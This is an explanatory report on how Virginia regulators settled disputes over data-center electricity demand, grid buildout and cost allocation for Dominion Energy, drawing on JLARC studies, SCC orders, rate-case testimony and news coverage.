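The SCC has settled the main disputes over data centers in Virginia using Dominion's own forecasts, contracts and cost studies. EPRI's estimate that data centers use a quarter of the state's electricity shows how large the industry is, but not how many power plants Dominion should build, who should pay for them, or how many planned data centers will open.

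### Who cited EPRI

JLARC named EPRI once in its December 2024 study, as a check on a forecast it had commissioned from the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center. The center based the forecast on past energy use. JLARC found the forecast's first five years in line with utilities' agreements, announced projects, and national research by EPRI and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The comparison with EPRI was a loose check, because EPRI's highest 2024 projection for 2030 was about twice its lowest.

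Marshall and the American Public Power Association both quoted EPRI's Virginia projections when they reported the study's release in February 2026, but neither was arguing for a policy.

*Under pressure from the SCC, Dominion reveals the true cost*, a November 2024 commentary in Virginia Mercury, put data centers at "a quarter of Dominion's sales" and blamed their growth for the company's return to fossil fuels. That number is similar to EPRI's but has a different origin, and it measures data centers' share of Dominion's sales rather than of electricity statewide.

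### How much to build

How much Dominion needs to build depends on peak load and on where customers use the power. EPRI's annual, statewide share gives neither.

In its integrated resource plan, Dominion forecasts long-term demand and sets out the plants it expects to build to meet it. *Prefiled Direct Testimony of Gregory Abbott* (2025) reports that Dominion's October 2024 plan projected data centers' peak load would grow by 8 GW by 2039. Abbott, a former deputy director at the SCC, testified for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a nonprofit that wants data centers to bear more of the costs. Four days before Dominion filed the plan, the SCC ordered it to rerun its model without future data center growth and to mark the transmission projects needed mainly for data centers.

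Without new data centers, Dominion's peak load would rise from 17,353 MW in 2024 to 18,608 MW in 2039, or 7% in 15 years, according to Virginia Mercury. With the projected 8 GW of data center growth, it would rise about 53%. About half of Dominion's roughly 200 planned transmission projects were solely for data centers. For planning, comparing peak load with and without new data centers is much more useful than EPRI's figure for data centers' share of electricity, because it isolates the growth that requires new plants and lines.

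The figures didn't settle which plants to build. Even without new data centers, Dominion's model still included new gas plants. The commentary attributed this to Dominion's limits on energy efficiency, solar power and storage in the model.

JLARC found that statewide electricity use would rise 183% by 2040 if nothing limited data center growth, and 15% if no new data centers opened, according to Cardinal News. JLARC called the higher forecast "unconstrained" because it did not consider whether enough plants and lines could be built, so the forecast is not a prediction. JLARC also modeled a case with half the unconstrained demand. Its consultant, Energy + Environmental Economics (E3), estimated what each case would require. The estimates below do not account for the Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law that phases out fossil-fuel power.

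| | Current system | Added by 2040, unconstrained demand | Added by 2040, half of that demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity in Virginia | 36,000 MW | 54,100 MW | 31,200 MW |
| Part due to data centers | | 35,600 MW | 12,800 MW |
| Transmission capacity between the Dominion zone and its neighbors | 8,700 MW | 3,500 MW | 3,100 MW |
| Net imports of electricity | 38 TWh | 62 TWh | 24 TWh |

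Even the lower case would take a large gas plant every two years for 15 years, which JLARC considered difficult.

In both cases, the model adds about 18,500 MW of generating capacity because of projected cheaper renewable power and fewer imports, not data centers. This gives some support to the industry's argument in *Direct Testimony of Josh Levi* (Levi, 2023). Levi told the SCC on behalf of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, that Dominion's investments would also serve manufacturers and other new industries. But those industries account for little of the projected growth in demand, and all of the extra transmission capacity between zones in the model is due to data centers.

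JLARC expected about 60% of data center growth to be in the territories of electric cooperatives, most of which plan to buy power for data centers on the market instead of building plants. Dominion would still have to carry much of that power over its lines. In 2022 it stopped connecting new data centers in Loudoun County for three months because the lines there lacked capacity. In July 2024 it warned customers that new large connections anywhere in its transmission zone would take one to three years longer than before.

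Buying power from elsewhere isn't a complete solution either. PJM's 2024 forecast for the Dominion zone largely matched JLARC's, and that August PJM projected that its whole region could be 1,663 MW short of generating capacity by 2029–2030.

### Who pays

Data centers can use a quarter of the electricity and cause more or less than a quarter of the costs. Dominion sorts its customers into classes and divides the cost of plants and lines among them, partly according to how much power each class uses at peak times. JLARC reported that Dominion assigned 26% of its generation costs and 16% of its transmission costs to GS-4, the class of large businesses that included most data centers. It assigned households 41% of generation costs and 55% of transmission costs. Data centers' share of peak demand is smaller than their share of annual use, which reduces their share of these costs. But a new line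 that Dominion builds only for data centers can add to costs far out of proportion to their share of use.

JLARC concluded that data centers were paying their full cost of service in 2024, but it expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month, in 2024 dollars, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. The 2024 finding covers the existing system, while the increase would come from new plants and lines. In the past, a large new customer usually lowered other people's bills by sharing the cost of existing plants. Data centers are growing so fast that Dominion would have to build new plants for them, and other customers would pay part of the cost.

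Dominion's witnesses cited JLARC's first finding as evidence that data centers pay their fair share. Abbott accepted the finding for the customer classes as a whole but not for data centers, because Dominion didn't track their costs separately. Abbott also objected that E3 had interviewed utilities and data center companies but no consumer advocates or cost experts at the SCC.

Virginia Mercury's commentary went further and argued that ordinary customers were subsidizing big technology companies. Its evidence was Dominion's estimate that data center growth would raise the company's spending by about 20%. The estimate doesn't establish a subsidy, because data centers might pay for the whole increase and Dominion hadn't calculated the effect on household bills.

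Better evidence came from the 2025 rate case, in which Dominion asked for $822 million more in annual revenue for 2026 and a further $345 million for 2027. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) granted $565.7 million and $209.9 million, which added $11.24 a month to a typical household's bill in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. The order also cited a Dominion cost study that separated the largest steady users, mainly data centers, from the rest of GS-4. The study compared what each group paid, after expenses, with Dominion's investment in serving it.

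| Return on Dominion's investment, 2024 | All services | Transmission only |
|---|---|---|
| Largest steady users | 6.28% | 3.01% |
| Rest of GS-4 | 20.75% | 22.41% |

Only outdoor lighting brought a lower return than the largest users. JLARC had looked at GS-4 as a whole, where the high payments of other large businesses could hide the low payments of data centers. The study therefore supports the claim that data centers paid too little, but it suggests that other businesses, not only households, made up at least part of the difference. The study also divided transmission costs differently from the way transmission rates are set, so the 3.01% is only a rough guide.

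The SCC put these users in a separate class, GS-5, starting in January 2027. The class covers customers with demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75%. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and at least 60% of the generation capacity, even if they use less. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies had proposed minimums of 75% and 50%, according to Inside Climate News' *Dominion Energy and Big Tech Maneuver Over Pivotal Rate Decision in Virginia*. The Data Center Coalition's lawyer objected that Dominion would lock in its earnings without promising to deliver power on time.

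Transmission costs came up again in July 2026, when Dominion sought to recover about $1.5 billion through a separate charge on bills. SCC attorney Andrew Major argued that new large customers benefited from "glaring cross-class subsidization" under every method of dividing the costs (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

In an order filed on July 31, the SCC approved a new division of costs that cut the increase for a typical household from $2.90 to $0.94 a month, according to Utility Dive. It also told Dominion to draft a policy that would make data centers pay directly for the substations and transmission lines that connect them to the grid. The direct payments could save households more, but the SCC must first approve the details.

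Google and Amazon had asked for the payments to be voluntary. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that Amazon wanted faster connections for developers who paid for their own equipment. Dominion and the technology companies also argued that the SCC should give GS-5 time to work before changing the rules again. After the order, the Data Center Coalition said that large users were already paying a growing share of transmission costs, while households' share was shrinking. *Microsoft 'preserving its ability' to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Microsoft had until November to appeal and kept that option open.

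The Piedmont Environmental Council welcomed the order but noted that it doesn't settle who pays for the most expensive projects. One is Valley Link, a planned 115-mile line that would bring more power to Northern Virginia. The SCC may later charge GS-5 customers for such lines, according to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). Assigning the cost of a regional line is harder because it serves many customers at once. The order doesn't cover new power plants either.

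A share of annual energy is most relevant to fuel costs, because most customers pay for fuel by the kilowatt-hour. Dominion expects to spend $4.35 billion on fuel and purchased power in the year to June 2027, 88% more than in 2021, according to the Reuters report *Virginia data center boom pushes Dominion deeper into costly power market* (McLaughlin, 2026). The cost per kilowatt-hour rose 53%, from 2.59 to 3.95 cents, and the rest of the increase came from supplying about 23% more electricity.

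Dominion expects to buy 23% of its supply on PJM's market, up from 14% in 2021. Its purchases would roughly double, from about 12 to 25 terawatt-hours, and the increase would account for around 60% of the growth in supply. At Dominion's estimated market price of 6.28 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 25 terawatt-hours would cost about $1.6 billion.

SCC staff argue that data center growth exposes Dominion to this more expensive market, which can raise everyone's bills. For example, if a utility supplies 100 TWh at an average of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys another 25 TWh for new data centers at 6 cents, the average rises to 3.6 cents. The data centers pay their full share, a fifth of the total energy cost, but everyone else's fuel cost still goes up by 20%.

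Dominion and the industry reply that data centers pay their costs and didn't cause the recent increases in household bills. Reuters' figures show that Dominion has come to rely much more on the market while demand has grown. They don't show how much of the increase in bills data centers caused, since fuel and market prices also change for other reasons.

The higher fuel costs could have raised the average monthly bill from $173 to $195. In September 2026 the SCC let Dominion recover $1 billion of those costs through bonds, according to *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs* (Locke, 2026). The bonds reduce the immediate increase, but customers still have to repay them.

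### How far to trust the queue

In February 2026 Dominion told the SCC that large customers had requested about 70,000 MW of power, nearly three times its record peak load of 24,678 MW (JoJack 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). That record probably covers everyone on Dominion's transmission network, including cooperatives, while the 17,353 MW in the resource plan probably covers only Dominion's own customers. About 25,000 MW of the requests were for projects due to connect by the end of 2031, and the other 45,000 MW had no connection date. Dominion was receiving about ten new requests a month, which together typically totaled 2,000 to 3,000 MW.

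The queue overstates future demand because it includes duplicate and speculative requests. A company that wants a single 300 MW campus may ask for power at three sites, which adds 900 MW to utilities' queues. A developer may also request power before it has a customer or the money to build.

Data centers connected to Dominion's network also draw far less power than they reserve. In 2025, they peaked at about 41% of their contracted capacity. At that ratio, the 25 GW due by 2031 would add about 10 GW to peak load if developers built all of it, and about 5 GW if they built half. The ratio could rise as buildings fill up.

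The same distinction weakens one of Abbott's criticisms of Dominion. Four months after filing a plan with 8 GW of data center growth, the company told investors that it had 40 GW in various stages of contracting. Abbott called this a quintupling of the projected load, but the 8 GW was expected peak load and the 40 GW was capacity that customers might reserve. If peak load is 41% of contracted capacity, 40 GW of contracts would mean about 16 GW of peak load, still twice the growth in the plan.

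When the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) set Dominion's rates in 2025, it counted the company's spending on data centers only where the customer had signed a service agreement, or where a letter authorizing construction was signed or pending. This was a stricter test than the size of the queue. Dominion can seek to recover further spending later if growth is faster. The SCC also ordered the company to submit its process for handling requests to a public review, and encouraged it to consider faster connections for projects that are ready to build or can adjust their power use.

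The cost is small if a developer drops out before Dominion builds anything, but after that the remaining customers may have to pay for plants and lines they don't need. GS-5 reduces this risk by requiring new customers to sign 14-year contracts. Those that leave early owe the minimum charges for the remaining years, less any relief if Dominion reassigns their capacity. New customers must also post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, which Dominion can cut by up to 70% for companies with good credit. For a 100 MW data center, that is $45 million to $150 million.

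These protections have gaps. Customers pay for plants and lines over 20 to 40 years, so a data center that closes after 14 years could leave much of the cost unpaid. The contract and collateral terms apply only to new customers that sign in or after January 2027. The minimum charges also apply to many data centers that connected earlier.

A data center can also stay open and buy its power from another supplier. Dominion told JLARC that if every eligible customer did so, more than $600 million a year in costs would shift to the remaining customers, or about $150 for a typical household. The SCC therefore applied the minimum generation charge to most large customers that switch suppliers in the future.

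GS-5 doesn't protect members of cooperatives, which face a different risk. Cooperatives buy power for data centers on PJM's market and have to pay PJM every week. One cooperative told JLARC that its weekly bill for data centers planned in its territory could be $20 million to $40 million, and more than $100 million during a severe winter storm. If a data center failed to pay, the cooperative's other members would have to cover the debt, and a large enough debt could bankrupt the cooperative.
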